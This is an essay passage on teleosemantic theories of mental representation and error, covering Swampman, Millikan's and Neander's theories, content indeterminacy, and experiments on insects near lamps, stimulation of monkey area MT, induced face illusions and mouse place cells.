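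Hacohen (2022), in *What Are Neural Representations?*, thinks this is the right notion of function for neuroscience. On Hacohen's account, a neural component represents something, relative to an explanation, if it can track that thing and the explanation relies on this ability. The main example is the reflex that keeps our gaze steady when our head moves. Nerve fibres from the inner ear fire at a rate that varies with head velocity. A group of brainstem cells turns this signal into a command for how fast the eyes should move, and sends it directly to the neurons that control the eye muscles and to a circuit that works out the eye position needed. The explanation of the reflex relies on the fibres' ability to track head velocity, so relative to that explanation, they represent head velocity. Researchers can establish this without knowing how the reflex evolved.

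Cummins's original definition fails the test, because it requires a part to be capable of performing its function. Fibres that misfired briefly could still be wrong, because they would keep the general ability, but if a drug destroyed their sensitivity to movement, they would lose the function. Following Godfrey-Smith, Hacohen replies that the function belongs to the type of fibre, so one person's fibres are malfunctioning when they cannot do what such fibres do in the explanation. Hacohen counts this as misrepresentation, though fibres that no longer respond to anything may not be representing at all.

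Neander asked how we identify the function of a type when its members do different things. Going by what most of them do seems unreliable. If an epidemic damaged these fibres in most people, most of the fibres would no longer track head velocity, but we would say that most people were ill, not that the fibres' function had changed.

Because these functions are relative to an explanation, the same fibres also have a function relative to an explanation of seasickness, which they help to cause. Hacohen accepts that what a neural state represents depends on the explanatory context, even though theories of content are usually required to rely only on facts independent of anyone's interests. If content does depend on context in this way, the argument from error supports only its weakest conclusion, which concerns what researchers assume when they speak of error. Garson objects to basing a theory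 of representation on such functions because interests and research goals are themselves representational, so the theory brings back the circularity it was meant to avoid.

Biologists may use both notions. Garson distinguishes proper functions from "minimal" ones, which are activities that a part's structure makes possible. The kneecap, for example, allows the knee to extend. If a crushed kneecap no longer does this, it has failed in the proper sense, but in the minimal sense it has only changed.

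### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by pure coincidence, produces an exact physical replica of him. This "Swampman" would talk like Davidson, and Davidson's friends and family would notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors, has never learned anything, and nobody made him.

On a selection theory, Swampman's heart is not for pumping and his eyes are not for seeing, because neither has a history of selection. His brain states have no functions and therefore no contents, so he has no thoughts, not even the false thought that he is Davidson. Suppose he enters the café with the unnoticed mirror and reaches for the reflected cup. Davidson would have done the same and would have misperceived where the cup was, but on this theory Swampman has made no mistake, because none of his states has accuracy conditions.

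Many people find this incredible. Theories that rely less on history give different answers:

| What gives the heart its function | Is a heart that cannot pump still for pumping? | Is Swampman's heart for pumping? |
|---|---|---|
| Past selection | Yes, because of its history | No |
| Contribution to biological goals | Yes, if other hearts of its type can pump | Yes, if he counts as part of a population whose hearts pump |
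| Self-maintaining organisation | Yes, if its type contributes by pumping | Yes |
| Nanay's modal theory | Yes, because pumping would help | Yes |
| Role in an explanation | Only if functions belong to types | Yes, relative to an explanation of his circulation |

Neander tries to weaken the intuition that Swampman has thoughts. Everything in nature that is as intricately organised as an eye got that way through selection or design, so we habitually infer a function from the appearance of one. This habit misleads us about Swampman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, someone could accept that his eyes have no function and still think that he has experiences. If consciousness depends only on the present state of the body, he will have a sensation of red whenever Davidson would. It will then seem to him that something is red, and that state has content. Dretske denied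 that consciousness depends only on the body's present state, so on his view two physically identical people could differ in what they feel. Neander and Papineau instead allow that someone could be conscious without having any states with content, so Swampman could have the sensation of red without its seeming to him that anything is red.

Millikan compares Swampman's heart to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. She presents her theory as a discovery about what functions are, like the discovery that water is H₂O. On her view, we can imagine that Swampman has thoughts, although he could not have them, just as people in 1700 could imagine water that was not H₂O, although there could not have been any. His present abilities are only signs of purpose, as red litmus paper is only a sign of acid. Other biological categories also depend on history, and her reply would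 be weak if they did not. For example, an exact double of someone's daughter, formed by accident, would not be their daughter.

The comparison with water is imperfect. Being H₂O explains how water behaves now, but a heart's present structure explains its beating equally well in Swampman and in Davidson. Millikan can reply that selection explains why ordinary hearts have that structure. Whether this reply is enough depends on what we want representations to explain.

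Papineau accepts that Swampman may well have thoughts. But Swampman is merely possible, and Papineau takes teleosemantics to be a claim about the actual world, where thoughts are states with selected functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections. Some critics argue that there are real cases like Swampman, or that for all we know there could be. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argue that Papineau's position becomes a form of functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal roles rather than by selection. Peter Schulte objects that it gives up the aim of reducing representation to something else. Schulte's objection is a serious problem for Papineau, because if representing just *is* having a certain selected function, nothing could represent without one, just as there could be no water without H₂O.

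Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain that on Shea's view Swampman's brain states have no settled contents when he first appears, but can acquire them as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. After he has successfully reached for cups enough times, he could misperceive one. Shea also allows a part to acquire a function by having helped its owner survive, so Swampman's heart could eventually have the function of pumping blood.

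Trained artificial networks raise a similar question, because they did not evolve either. Landau and Keren think that a theory based only on evolution will struggle to explain how large language models could represent anything, and that Shea's appeal to learning and design is more promising. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also considers training history as a source of success conditions. These models are first adjusted repeatedly to get better at predicting the next word in a text, and some are then trained further with a reward signal that stands in for human reviewers. The most obvious function that training could give them is predicting words. To show that an internal state also has the function of tracking cats, one would have to show that tracking cats contributed to the model's success. It is also doubtful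 that such training confers functions under Garson's theory, because it adjusts a single network and does not obviously retain some competing parts while eliminating others.

Swampman is a problem for the claim that purposes need a past, but errors might still require a purpose. Someone who thinks Swampman misperceives the cup can say that his visual system has a function because it already contributes to his survival. Swampman would be a counterexample to premise 4 only if he could be wrong without having any purposes.

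### Finding out what a part is for

Researchers can know that some neurons respond to a chemical and affect an animal's movements without knowing what those neurons are for. If functions come from natural selection, researchers also need evidence that this effect helped the animal's ancestors. Baker and colleagues suggest using data on how the neural process evolved, and cite work that uses the evolutionary tree to narrow down which behaviours neuroscientists should study. If a function comes from learning, researchers can sometimes observe the learning, or change the feedback and see whether the behaviour changes.

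For forward-looking theories, Baker and colleagues recommend starting with the whole animal. Researchers would infer its goals from its behaviour, note the errors it tends to make, and look for representations that explain both its successes and its errors. Recognising an error requires knowing the animal's goal, but the method need not be circular, because flexible behaviour can provide evidence of a goal before anyone has identified an error. Suppose a worm reaches the same patch of food from many places in a dish, and finds another route when an experimenter blocks its path. This suggests that reaching the food is its goal, and a turn away from the food can then count as a failure.

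Backward-looking and forward-looking theories give the same result for chemical sensing in *C. elegans*, since it plausibly helped the worm's ancestors survive and still helps living worms. Baker and colleagues think researchers can safely leave the choice between the theories open when an animal's behaviour is this simple.

The primary visual cortex is a much harder case, because researchers disagree about its purpose. Suppose a blurred photograph of a dog activates an unusually large number of its cells. If the cortex is for encoding scenes with few active cells, this is a poor response. If the cortex is for supporting object recognition, the response succeeds as long as later areas can use it to identify the dog. If the cortex is for handling uncertainty, the widespread activity may be right, because it could signal that the image is unclear.

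Researchers have supported the proposal about object recognition by comparing cells in the brain with units in artificial networks. A close match would be evidence that the cortex is well suited to recognising objects, but a part can be well suited to a task that isn't its purpose. A selection theorist would also need evidence that the cortex came to be organised this way because it helped with recognition. A goal-contribution theorist would need evidence that this help regularly contributes to animals' survival or reproduction. Such evidence might support all three proposals, since an organ can have several functions. The response to the blurred dog could then fail at one function, saving energy, while succeeding at another, supporting recognition.

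## Which content the purpose fixes

Some ocean bacteria can live only where there is very little oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer the bacteria down into the oxygen-poor sediment on the ocean floor. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they follow it upwards and die. Dretske discussed these bacteria in 1986, when he was looking for what he called "nature's way of making a mistake".

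On Dretske's theory, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. The magnetosomes seem to have a function, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that there are several ways to describe it. If their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, the bar magnet causes an error, because the water above contains more. It also causes an error if their function is to indicate the direction of the Earth's magnetic north. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field immediately around the bacterium, whatever its source, the magnet causes no error. The bacteria die whichever description is right. A purpose therefore makes error possible only if it settles, at least roughly, what the state is supposed to represent.

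The history of selection doesn't obviously settle which content the purpose fixes. Magnetosomes led earlier bacteria away from oxygen by lining up with the local magnetic field, so if selection favoured them for doing one, it also favoured them for doing the other.

This is the distality problem, which also affected the purely statistical theories. Denying that bacteria represent anything would not solve it, because it arises for people too. When someone sees a chair across the room, their visual state seems to represent the chair and not the light it reflects, and adding a purpose has not yet explained why.

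### New routes to the same thing

Suppose a bacterium could also find oxygen-poor water by moving towards the dark. A state that either cue could trigger would not represent only the direction of the local field. But it could still represent "the field points this way or it is darker this way", and the bar magnet would again cause no error. Each further cue would only add another alternative to that content.

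Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to keep learning new signs of the same thing, without a fixed limit. Joan, who took a small fox for a cat, may first have recognised cats by sight and later learned that the tinkle of a collar or the rattle of a cat flap means a cat is near. She can go on learning such signs all her life, so no fixed list of sights and sounds includes everything that could come to trigger her state, but all the signs are signs of a cat. Dretske concluded that learning gives a state like Joan's the function of indicating the distant thing, here a cat, rather than its signs.

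Philosophers disagree about whether this works. At any given moment Joan has learned only a limited number of signs, so one could say that her state represents whichever signs she has learned by then. Dretske needs a reason to think that the state's function stays the same as she learns more.

The proposal also implies that a system cannot misrepresent unless it can learn, which is a problem for innate perception. If a frog's way of detecting prey is innate and never picks up new cues, then the frog misrepresents nothing even when an experimenter makes it hallucinate a worm. Some psychologists also think that people have innate concepts. By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement, though he still thought that a state needs learning to have the kind of content that explains behaviour. This allows innate states to have content, but it does not explain why that content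 should concern things at a distance.

### What the consumer needs

Millikan looks for a representation's content in its use. Her theory, biosemantics, treats every representation as a message from a producer to one or more consumers. For example, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The first beaver is the producer and the others are the consumers. For a neural representation, the producer and consumer are parts of the same animal, such as a frog's visual system and the mechanism that shoots out its tongue.

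Natural selection or learning must have shaped the producer and the consumer to work together. Artiga explains in *Signaling without Cooperation* why this is plausible for signals between animals. Senders would stop sending if they gained nothing from the response, and receivers would come to ignore signals that didn't benefit them.

On Millikan's theory, one can work out the content of the splash in three steps:

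1. Find out what the consumers' response is for. Diving protected earlier beavers from danger, which helps to explain why beavers still dive at a splash.
2. Ask what made the response succeed on those earlier occasions. Millikan calls the circumstances that belong to this explanation Normal conditions.
3. Find the rule that links each signal to the condition that had to hold for that signal. A splash at place *l* and time *t* had to go with danger at place *l* and time *t*.

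Millikan calls this a mapping rule. Changing the place or time of the splash changes the place or time of the danger it represents. Honeybee dances follow a richer rule. A returning bee waggles along a short line, and the length and direction of this run correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. Suppose that each second of waggling stands for a kilometre. A two-second dance is then inaccurate if the nectar is one kilometre away, even if no bee has danced about that location before.

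Normal conditions do not have to be common. Beavers might be so nervous that they usually splash when there is no danger. Those splashes would still represent danger, and so be false, because diving helped the beavers' ancestors only when there was danger. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* mention such over-cautious warnings as one of Millikan's reasons for rejecting theories based on reliable signs. Her theory requires only that the signal coincided with danger often enough for the consumers to benefit.

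The theory also applies to the bacteria. Earlier bacteria benefited from getting away from oxygen, and following a magnetic field helped only because it let them do this. According to the lecture notes, the magnetosomes therefore represent something like "this way is away from the poisonous oxygen", which is false when the bar magnet pulls the bacteria upwards. The frog's state represents food for the same reason, since light and retinal images don't nourish frogs. Unlike Dretske's first solution, this theory doesn't require the bacteria or the frog to learn anything.

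Philosophers usually appeal to the mapping rule to argue that a frog's visual states represent food but not the air and gravity the frog also needs to catch and digest it. Different states correspond to food in different places, but air and gravity have to be there whichever state occurs, and also when none does. They are therefore background conditions and not part of any state's content.

### What the producer responds to

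Karen Neander starts instead from the system that produces the representation. For her, a sensory system responds to something if that thing causes the system to do something. Selection can favour a system for responding to a certain cause by producing a certain state, and that state then represents that cause.

This cause could still be too close to the receptors, because selection favoured the frog's eyes for responding to patterns of light as well as to objects. Neander therefore adds a second clause. Let C be a possible content and P something nearer in the chain of causes. A sensory state R represents C and not P if:

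1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things by responding to the light they reflect, but not the other way round. So the second clause excludes the light, and the state represents something small, dark and moving.

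The first clause stops the same reasoning from extending to food, even though responding to small, dark, moving things was useful only as a way of getting fed. A thing's size, shade and movement affect the frog's eyes, but its nutritional value doesn't. The frog's ancestors were not visually sensitive to nutritional value either, and selection cannot favour a system for a sensitivity it never had.

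Neander intends the theory for sensory systems in animals, but the same reasoning would exclude oxygen from what the magnetosomes represent, because oxygen plays no part in turning them. The bar magnet then causes an error only if the magnetosomes represent the Earth's field rather than the local one.

Critics have objected to the requirement that a content be a cause. We judge distance partly from visual cues that are correlated with it but not caused by it. Todd Ganson argues that Neander's theory cannot explain how the resulting states represent distance. Others doubt that the second clause fits with her basic idea. Peter Schulte thinks it does, but that it gives the wrong contents in some possible cases, and arguably in real cases of smell.

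### Three snaps of a frog's tongue

The frog's visual state might represent food, as Millikan's theory implies; something small, dark and moving, as Neander's implies; or a fly. Each column of the table is based on one of these possible contents.

| What the frog snaps at | "Frog food" | "A fly" | "Something small, dark and moving" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| A small, dark, moving pellet | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Accurate |
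| An experimenter's hand, after brain damage | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |

Snapping at the pellet is misdirected whichever column gives the right content, because the frog snaps to get food and a pellet isn't food. But the snap comes from a misrepresentation only if the state represents food or a fly. If the state represents something small, dark and moving, it represents the pellet correctly, and the snap fails because the pellet, unlike most such things, isn't edible.

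The hand, however, is neither food nor a fly nor small, so if the frog produces the same state for it as for prey, that state is inaccurate in all three columns. We can therefore call it an error without first choosing among the three contents. The purpose must rule out "hand" as part of the content, but it doesn't have to pick out a single content. This assumes that the damage affects how the frog's visual system classifies things, not just how its tongue moves.

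"Food" and "a fly" agree in every row, so these cases don't distinguish them. An edible beetle would distinguish them, since it is food but not a fly, and so would a fly too poisonous to eat.

A snap can also succeed when the state that causes it is inaccurate. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, notes that in some systems a state can occur when the useful condition holds but its usual cue is missing. Suppose a brain-damaged frog snaps at a large, pale, edible grub. The state that causes the snap is accurate if it represents food, but inaccurate if it represents something small, dark and moving, even though the frog gets a meal.

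### Three ways to leave the content open

Philosophers use the name "the indeterminacy problem" for at least three different problems with teleosemantics. One is whether a representation is about a near cause or a distant one, which Dretske faced with the bacteria. Millikan avoids this problem by asking what fed the frog, and Neander by asking which response, to the near cause or to the distant one, was a means to the other.

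A separate problem arises when properties always occur together. Fodor imagined that, where frogs live, all flies are small, dark, moving things and vice versa. The same object has both properties, so neither comes before the other in the causal chain. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would then have been equally good for the frog's ancestors. Fodor concluded that we can describe the function of the frog's detector either way, and that content which depends on our choice of description is not a natural fact about the frog.

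The assumption is unrealistic, but some indeterminacy remains without it, because several properties can be jointly involved in selection. Neander imagines a population of antelopes with a new form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The new form lets them take up more oxygen, so they can climb to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. As a result, they are better fed and resist disease better. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all of these effects, and it is hard to single out one as its function. The frog's detector has a similar history. It responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, and eating them helped it survive and reproduce. The prey's size and movement matter early in this explanation and its nutritional value matters later, even if many small, dark, moving things are inedible.

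Millikan and Neander can each answer both of these problems. Nutritional value explains why catching the thing helped the frog, and size and movement explain why the frog's eyes responded, even if these properties always occur together. But Millikan and Neander select different parts of this history, since Millikan bases content on what helped the frog and Neander bases it on what the frog's eyes responded to.

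Nicholas Agar proposes the content "small, dark, moving frog food", which includes every property that contributed to selection. The state is then wrong when the pellet causes it, and also when the large, pale grub does. Manolo Martínez instead proposes that the state represents whatever explains why these properties so often occur together. On his view, this is the fly, a natural kind whose members tend to be small, dark, mobile and nutritious.

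### Food or a moving speck?

Neander argues against counting the pellet as an error. When a healthy frog snaps at a pellet, its visual system is doing just what selection designed it to do, so it seems strange to her to say that it has got something wrong. She accepts that healthy people often make mistakes, but thinks this is because we learn and draw inferences, and a sound method of inference can still lead to a false conclusion.

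The argument isn't decisive, because the mirror in the café fooled a healthy visual system too. A defender of "food" can say the pellet puts the frog in a similar position. The defender can add that being small and dark doesn't explain why catching something nourished a frog, and only made the thing likely to be food.

Neander's argument from vision science is stronger. According to standard theories of vision, the brain represents an object's surface features before it represents the deeper properties that matter for survival. If the frog's visual state represented only food, it would skip the first stage. This objection matters more for explaining how the frog's brain processes what it sees than for explaining why frogs have a snapping mechanism at all. Withrington (2024), in *Frogs recognize prey*, appeals instead to the study of animal behaviour and argues that theories based on benefit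 don't yield the contents that researchers in that field have independent reasons to ascribe.

Bergman thinks philosophers disagree here because they want content both to make sense of what the animal does and to reflect what it can tell apart. A frog that takes something for food has a good reason to snap at it, but the frog cannot tell a fly from a pellet.

Martínez has shown how to measure the conflict. Suppose the state occurs 100 times, always because of something small, dark and moving, that 80 of these things are edible, and that the frog never misses. If the state represents something small, dark and moving, it is accurate all 100 times but leads to a meal only 80 times. If it represents food, it is accurate only 80 times but leads to a meal every time it is accurate. The first content makes the state more likely to be accurate, the second makes its accuracy more valuable to the frog,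 and the state's purpose doesn't determine which of these matters more.

Millikan may no longer hold quite the view that others attribute to her. She earlier claimed that the state represents food, but Bergman cites her 2024 article, *Teleosemantics and the Frogs*, as having "a different take" on the example.

### Healthy food with no crow nearby

If content depends on what the consumer needs in order to succeed, it may become far too specific. An infected fly could kill the frog, and so could a nearby crow. Since the frog's ancestors benefited only when neither was present, Neander argues that on Millikan's theory the state must represent something like "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby". In another of her examples, a male hoverfly chases a female. His ancestors' chases led to offspring only if the female was fertile and survived to lay eggs that hatched. Millikan's theory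 would then imply that he misrepresents a female who is about to be eaten by a bat.

If the content included everything that success requires, bad luck would also count as misrepresentation. A frog that caught a good fly just before being caught by a crow would have misperceived the fly.

Millikan replies that the producer also limits the content, contrary to the common view that only the consumer matters on her theory. The frog's visual system could have the function of producing states that correspond to uninfected food only if it were sensitive to something that carried information about infection, and she thinks there is no such thing. Martínez objects that frogs can detect even conditions this specific, in the sense Millikan needs. The look of a dark speck makes it more likely that food is present and, if most flies are healthy, that healthy food is present.

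Papineau tries to settle what a state represents by considering only what the consumer does without help from other systems. He thinks the frog's snapping mechanism has the specific function of catching flying insects, so the state represents a flying insect. Bergman asks why its specific function isn't to catch non-poisonous flying insects, since no other part of the frog has the job of avoiding poisonous ones.

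Neander's theory risks the opposite error. If her second clause fails, as several critics think it does, her theory shifts the content towards the light on the retina, or even the activity in the optic nerve. Both theories therefore need an extra principle to avoid placing the content at one end of the causal chain, and neither principle is generally accepted.

### More than one content

Daniel Dennett sees no problem in saying that the frog's state has no single, exact content. Papineau once held a similar view about animals that lack beliefs and desires, but later gave it up. Shea also allows some indeterminacy.

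Bergman defends the view by arguing that researchers who know all the relevant facts about the frog still disagree about what its state represents, and that a good explanation is that there is no single right answer. Bergman compares this with vague words such as "bald". Nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald, but a man with a full head of hair plainly isn't. Similarly, the frog's state may be indeterminate between food, a fly and a moving speck, but it certainly doesn't represent a distant helicopter.

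The limits matter because some kinds of indeterminacy would make error impossible. Saul Kripke pointed out that a word's past uses fit endlessly many rules for its future use. If nothing favoured one of these rules over the others, any future use could count as correct. Bergman thinks teleosemantics mostly avoids this problem, because a content has to help explain why the frog's ancestors succeeded. The theory may still need to exclude artificial contents such as "an insect before next year, or a pellet after that", which fit the ancestors' successes equally well. Bergman would exclude them using a general distinction between natural and artificial similarities, which philosophers need elsewhere too.

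Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, explains how a state with several contents could still be wrong. The article divides a successful catch into eight steps, from a dark speck crossing the frog's field of vision to a well-fed frog that is more likely to reproduce. A new episode can resemble the successful catches of the frog's ancestors in only some of these steps. With the pellet, the resemblance holds until the speck turns out not to be an insect. The state is therefore accurate in one respect and inaccurate in another, which makes accuracy a matter of degree.

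Bergman no longer relies on the comparison with vagueness. The acceptable ways of making "tall" precise have no sharp boundary, whereas the frog's state has a definite set of contents. This set seems to include the image on the retina, though almost nobody thinks the frog represents that image. Bergman leaves open whether to accept this content or adopt a more restrictive theory.

Indeterminacy would be much harder to accept for human beliefs. If Joan believes there is a cat in front of her and the animal is not a cat, her belief is simply false, and it would be odd to call it partly accurate because the animal is small and furry. Bergman argues that beliefs have more definite contents because we use them in inferences. Martínez doubts that teleosemantics can explain this for every belief, citing the belief that there was food inside the volcano Pinatubo during its eruption. Nobody could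 have acted successfully on that belief, so past successes don't seem to determine its content.

Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Situated Neural Representations*, holds that a neural state's content need only be definite enough for the animal to guide its behaviour. Neuroscientists can discover that content by finding what the neurons respond to most strongly in good conditions. It doesn't matter whether we call it "fly", "food" or "small dark moving entity", as long as these labels apply to the same things in the animal's usual surroundings.

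This is reasonable for a frog by its pond, where the choice of label would rarely affect which snaps count as errors. But once an experimenter throws a pellet, the labels no longer apply to the same things. Piccinini's separate account of error might help. On this account, a system misrepresents something if another representation available to it would have predicted the incoming signals better. For example, someone who mistakes a horse for a cow on a dark night expects it to moo, and would have predicted better with the representation of a horse. But if the frog has no other state that fits pellets better, this account gives no reason to call its snap a misrepresentation, even though it has swallowed a pellet.

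## Experiments that send behaviour astray

Researchers can make an animal's behaviour miss its goal by changing its surroundings, its brain, or the sensory signals that reach its brain. They can describe the result purely as causes and effects, and then ask what is added by saying that the animal misrepresented something. The experiments also help to distinguish errors caused by damage from errors that a healthy animal makes in unsuitable conditions.

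### Insects around a lamp

Written records of people trapping insects with light go back to around 1 AD, but until recently there were few three-dimensional measurements of how insects fly around a lamp. Some researchers thought insects head for the light as they would for a gap in the foliage. Others thought insects steer by the moon and mistake the lamp for it. To test these ideas, Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues analysed 477 short videos of wild insects in Costa Rica (*Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, 2024). In a laboratory, they also attached reflective markers to moths and dragonflies and tracked which way their bodies tilted.

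The insects mostly flew at right angles to the lamp, with their backs tilted towards it, and rarely flew straight at it. Fabian and colleagues measured the direction of the tilt by the cosine of the angle, seen from above, between it and the direction of the lamp. The cosine is 1 if the back tilts straight towards the lamp and −1 if it tilts straight away. Near a lamp, it was between 0.79 and 0.84 for the four kinds of insect in the main comparison. For the common darter dragonfly, one of the four, it was 0.17 in the dark.

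The causal explanation is a reflex, the dorsal light response, which makes most flying insects turn their backs towards the brightest part of their view. An insect's wings push it roughly in the direction its back faces, so tilting its back towards a lamp also steers it towards the lamp, and it ends up circling. An insect flying away from the lamp climbs steeply and stalls, and one flying over it flips upside down and dives. Fabian and colleagues reproduced all three patterns in a simulation in which the insects tilted their backs towards the light. In 300 five-second runs, the simulated insects typically stayed at about the same distance from the lamp. Without the tilting, they typically moved away at 1.85 metres per second.

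This explanation doesn't include the idea of error. Saying that the insect misrepresents which way is up assumes that the reflex has a purpose. For as long as insects have flown, the sky has been the brightest thing around them, so turning their backs to the light has kept them upright. If the reflex is for keeping insects upright, tilting towards a lamp is a failure, though the same tilt would have succeeded if the light had come from the sky. When Fabian and colleagues pointed an ultraviolet bulb upwards from a tripod, insects circled, stalled or flipped over in 69 of 83 videos. When ultraviolet light came down from a white sheet stretched overhead, they did so in only 8 of 55.

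The older explanations assume different purposes, and so different errors. An insect heading for a gap in the foliage would be wrong about where it could escape, and an insect steering by the moon would be wrong about its heading. These errors would also lead to different flight paths. An insect steering by the moon, for example, has to keep it on the same side to hold a constant heading. When Fabian and colleagues switched from one lamp to another, insects circled the new lamp in 37 videos, and in 25 of these they reversed direction, which put the lamp on their other side. Such results help to identify the mechanism behind the behaviour, and so which purpose to judge it by, but they don't show by themselves that the mechanism has a purpose.

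The insect need not be malfunctioning, because its reflex works the same way near a lamp as under the sky. It is less certain that the insect misrepresents anything. Its brain might accurately represent only where the brightest light is, much as the frog's might represent only a moving speck. The reflex might also work without representing anything. The case for a false representation of "up" would be stronger if an insect combined brightness with other signs of gravity, such as the way its legs hang, because the vertical is what all these signs indicate. Some species may rely less on light. Three oleander hawkmoths flew near the lamps without circling them or flipping over, though Fabian and colleagues do not know why.

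### Moving dots and a weak current

Stimulating the brain with an electrode can cause an animal to make errors without changing anything outside it. Stimulating area MT, which processes visual motion, shifts monkeys' reports of which way dots are moving. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, explain how they measured this shift.

A monkey kept its eyes on a central point while dots appeared in a window to one side. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest moved at random. The monkey then looked at one of two lights to report the direction, and received a drink if it was right. On a random half of the trials, a weak current ran through an electrode in MT for as long as the dots were visible. The neurons around the electrode respond most strongly to the same direction of motion, their preferred direction.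 Newsome and colleagues tested 62 sites in three monkeys. The current had a statistically reliable effect at 30 sites, and at 29 of these it shifted the monkey's answers towards the preferred direction.

They expressed the effect as the extra percentage of dots that would have had to move in the preferred direction to change the answers by the same amount. This was 7.7 per cent at one site and 20.1 per cent at another. Let p(c) be the probability that the monkey reports the preferred direction when c per cent of the dots move that way, with c negative if they move the opposite way. At the first site, the current changed p(c) to about p(c + 7.7). So with the current on and 5 per cent of the dots moving in the opposite direction, the monkey answered about as it normally would if 2.7 per cent had moved in the preferred direction.

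In causal terms, the current made neurons fire, which changed where the monkey looked. Saying that the monkey's brain misrepresented the motion adds that the neurons' activity was supposed to match the dots and did not. But at both of these sites, the current also made the monkey report the preferred direction more often when the dots really were moving that way, so a correct answer became more likely. The current was an unusual cause of neural activity whether or not the dots were moving in the preferred direction, so having an unusual cause can't be what makes a neural state inaccurate.

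This experiment involves two purposes. Training gave the monkey's eye movement the purpose of earning a drink, while MT presumably has a purpose in seeing motion even when there is no reward. If the experimenters had trained the monkey to look at the light opposite to the direction of motion, the correct eye movement would have been different, but the activity in MT could still have represented the same motion. The experimenters' rule therefore determines whether the monkey's answer is right, but not whether it saw the dots correctly.

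The current might instead have pushed the monkey's eyes towards one of the lights without affecting what it saw, misdirecting the movement without causing a misperception. Newsome and colleagues think this is very unlikely, because the positions of the lights varied between experiments and were not tied to a particular direction of motion. The current also had little or no effect when the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons do not cover. In one case, two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart had opposite preferred directions, and stimulating them shifted the monkey's answers in opposite ways.

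Pohl and colleagues describe the experiment as enhancing the sensory representation of motion direction. *Neural Representations Observed* argues that representations are as real as neurons because neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate them. The experiment is good evidence that MT activity affects perceptual judgements, but it does not by itself show that the activity has accuracy conditions.

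### A face on a box

People can describe the effects of electrical brain stimulation more fully than monkeys, which can report only what their training allows. In *Facephenes and rainbows*, Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) stimulated the fusiform face area of a patient who already had electrodes on the underside of his brain for medical reasons. He reported seeing an illusory face whatever object he was looking at. Stimulating nearby sites that responded more to colour made him see rainbows. In both cases he said the object had not changed.

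The patient was a 26-year-old Japanese man with epilepsy. Discover's *Facephenes*, a magazine article about the study, gives some of his remarks in translation. When he looked at a box, he briefly saw two eyes and a mouth, wondered what they were, and then saw only the box. He saw a sideways face on a ball, like a cartoon character's. When he looked at an experimenter, the experimenter's face seemed to turn into an anime character's.

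His visual state was inaccurate if it represented a face on the box. His beliefs may have been accurate, since his puzzlement suggests that he did not think the face was real. He also did nothing inappropriate, such as greeting the box. The error about the experimenter was more specific, because a face was there and only its features were wrong. So if the state represented only that a face was present, it was inaccurate only for the box.

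Calling the state inaccurate also assumes that it was for perceiving what was in front of him. Someone who imagines a face on a box does not misrepresent the box, even if imagining and seeing involve some of the same brain activity. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing in the human temporal cortex* reports a similar case, in which stimulation made one participant perceive a face while his eyes were closed. This was a hallucination if the state was working as perception, but no more false than a daydream if it was working as imagery. His description of the face would not settle which it was by itself, but it would help to know whether he thought that someone was there.

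The evidence from face areas is still thin. Schalk and colleagues studied one patient, and Discover notes that in a 2012 study stimulation distorted faces but the patient did not report seeing them on other objects. In the participant who saw a face with his eyes closed, stimulating one face-selective site changed how faces looked to him, but stimulating two others about a centimetre away did not. A site can therefore respond to faces even if stimulating it does not noticeably change how they look. Schalk and colleagues note that activity in face areas often carries information about other kinds of object, but stimulating those areas in their patient did not change how those objects looked. They suggest that information scientists can decode from brain activity may play no part in behaviour.

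### Mice on a virtual track

Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a certain place. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (2020), Robinson, Descamps and colleagues tested whether this activity affects what the animal does. Their mice ran along a two-metre virtual track with their heads fixed. To get sugar water, a mouse had to wait in a certain zone for three seconds and lick at least three times. It failed if it licked more than ten times outside this zone or ran on to the end wall. Before stimulation, the mice succeeded on 61 per cent of trials.

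Robinson and colleagues first recorded about 600 neurons in each session to find out which were place cells and where on the track they fired. They then used light to activate a chosen group as the mouse crossed a point in the middle of the track, before the reward zone.

| Cells activated | Sessions and mice | Change in licking at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Place cells for the reward zone | 12 sessions, 8 mice | Increased |
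| Place cells for the start of the track | 9 sessions, 7 mice | No detectable increase |
| Cells that were not place cells | 10 sessions, 6 mice | No detectable increase |

The third group included more responding neurons than either of the others, so the extra licking did not come just from exciting more of the hippocampus. In the place-cell sessions, only about 14 of the targeted cells responded on average, usually less strongly than when the mouse is in the place itself. The mice were more likely to run past the reward zone when the experimenters activated cells for the start of the track rather than cells for the reward zone.

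Activating the cells might bring on the action that usually accompanies their firing, without any false representation of place. The cells for the reward zone normally fire while the mouse slows down and licks, and the cells for the start normally fire while it runs fast. This is a simpler causal explanation than the natural one, that the mice that licked too early represented themselves as already in the reward zone and the mice that ran too far may have represented themselves as further back. The mice that overshot also licked less in the reward zone. Robinson and colleagues take this to be consistent with a failure to identify the zone, but a mouse with a lingering tendency to run might also lick less there.

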